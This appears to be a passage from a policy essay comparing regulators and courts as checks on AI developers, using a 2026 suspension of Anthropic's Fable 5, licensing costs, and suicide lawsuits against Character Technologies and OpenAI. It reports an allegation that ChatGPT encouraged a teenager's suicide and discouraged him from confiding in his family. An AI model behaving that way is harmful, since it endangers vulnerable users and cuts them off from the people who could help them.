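The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could have produced a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to repair the model or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the letter did not affect. If Anthropic is right, officials kept a useful product from its customers for 18 days to remove an ability that anyone could get elsewhere, whereas if Sacks is right, they stopped a dangerous model three days after its release.

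Outsiders cannot easily decide between them, because the department never published a test that the model had failed. On 2 June the president had ordered officials to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and to decide which results should cause concern. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that this work was almost certainly unfinished when the letter went out ten days after the order.

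Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments can object to an ordinary export licence application.

The letter's legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. For access to count as an export, a foreigner must also receive the technology itself, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. The department might reply that a competitor could train a copy on millions of these answers. A company challenged the order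 in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

The government acted quickly, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create one. The European Commission has had such a power since August. Anthropic's later draft bill would have a judge decide whether to block a model.

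The letter has also changed how other companies behave. The June order asks developers to voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that a developer can need permission in practice even when no law requires it.

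The episode also suggests that an AI regulator may lean toward approving unsafe models, while drug regulators tend to delay good drugs. Officials get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, because the people whom the delayed drug would have saved rarely find out. When the government suspended Fable 5, the company and its users complained immediately, and Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole industry. The people whom a bad approval might kill in a future pandemic can't complain in advance, because they don't know who they are.

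### Whether licences protect the companies that have them

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Others call this regulatory capture. A licensed company may welcome the rules because they cost its smaller competitors proportionally more.

Drug regulation provides some evidence that licensing can favor large companies. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that after the rules tightened in 1962, small American drug companies became far less productive in research. The largest companies' research productivity fell much less, and they more than made up for it in sales because they had fewer competitors.

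Neel Guha and ten co-authors discuss disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They warn that licensing could reduce competition and that the government lacks the technical knowledge to run it. They also think many proposals promise too much, because a rule that serves one aim can defeat another. For example, a licence that requires a developer to keep its model's weights secret makes theft harder but also stops independent researchers from examining the model.

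A licence costs the biggest developers little relative to what they spend on training. If each application cost $20 million, that would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20 percent to that of a $100 million one. Supporters of licensing would exempt the cheaper model by setting the threshold high enough. The FDA charged more than $4 million for a full drug application in 2025, but the agency can waive the fee for a small company's first application. China also spares small companies most of the work through a separate route for apps that use a model already on file.

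These measures help companies well below the frontier, but not the next few entrants, whom a long wait for approval could ruin. Guha and colleagues are right about those entrants, and a regulator could help them only by deciding quickly.

Lawsuits also affect competition, but differently. A large developer can afford lawyers and a settlement that would put a small developer out of business. But a company too poor to pay damages can skimp on safety and undercut a careful competitor.

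Officials can favor or punish particular companies even if the industry has not captured them. A report by Amazon researchers led to the June order, and Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computers but also sells its own AI models. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already removed Anthropic from the Pentagon, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove favoritism, but favoritism is hard to rule out when officials publish no standard.

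### How fast the courts have moved

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google on 22 October. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle.

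Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its formal answer in November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that he had broken its terms of use. He had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's standard model before his parents sued and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

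The table sets these cases beside some of the other procedures and the speed of development.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 to the government's order | 3 days |
| The order to the end of the controls | 18 days |
| Average gap between Anthropic's leading models, November 2025 to June 2026 | About 7 weeks |
| Filing an AI service in China (unofficial estimate) | 3 to 6 months |
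| *Raine*: death to OpenAI's answer | 7.5 months |
| FDA approval of a standard drug, median in 2001 | About 14 months |
| *Garcia*: death to the judge's ruling | Nearly 15 months |
| *Garcia*: death to settlement | About 22 months |

At that pace, a company would release 13 or 14 leading models in the time *Garcia* took to settle. The FDA's pace would also be too slow for AI, since a model that waited 14 months for approval would be obsolete by the time it went on sale.

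OpenAI and Character Technologies both changed their products before any court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations with users under 18. Newspapers, legislators and the Federal Trade Commission were also putting pressure on the companies by then, so the lawsuits may deserve only part of the credit.

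The settlement may have been good for the families, but it leaves a larger problem for people who want courts to guide developers. No jury decided how much care a chatbot's maker owes a teenager, and no appeals court considered whether the app was a product or its words were speech. Other judges can draw on Judge Conway's ruling but do not have to follow it. If companies settle the strongest cases, developers may not know for years what courts will require. In Kolstad and his co-authors' model, that kind of uncertainty leads companies to take too little care.

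Courts can also drive useful products off the market. Thousands of American families sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, claiming that it caused birth defects. Juries in such cases see the injured child but not the women the drug would help. The company still won most of the trials, and studies did not support the claim, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of defending it. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

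### The same few experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), one of the Bendectin cases, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. A judge in an AI case will have to do the same, and may have no settled science to compare the testimony with. Each side hires its own experts, and the judge can appoint a neutral one, but will have to choose from the same small group of people that a licensing authority would want to employ.

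According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 71 percent of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, up from about 41 percent in 2011. AI companies also have the most advanced models and the computers needed to study them, so a professor may know a great deal about AI in general and little about the model in a particular case.

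Some of the leading critics of regulation work for developers too. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and one of Guha's co-authors, is joining as its first chief global affairs officer.

After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to assign engineers to work alongside government testers and to give the government computing power for its tests. This will probably help officials understand the models, but they will then rely on the company they are checking to supply the equipment and some of the explanations.

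*Certified Safe*, which takes the Federal Aviation Administration as its model, notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. But the agency also approved the Boeing 737 MAX and let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment. Two of the aircraft crashed abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Money can reduce the shortage of experts. Fees paid by drug companies let the FDA hire the reviewers who halved its approval times, and a few frontier developers could easily pay for a hundred examiners. At $1 million each, the examiners would cost $100 million a year, a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Courts can't raise money in the same way, although a judge can make the parties share the cost of a neutral expert. Courts could also use a regulator's reports as evidence, so that each judge wouldn't have to find an expert who understood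 the model.
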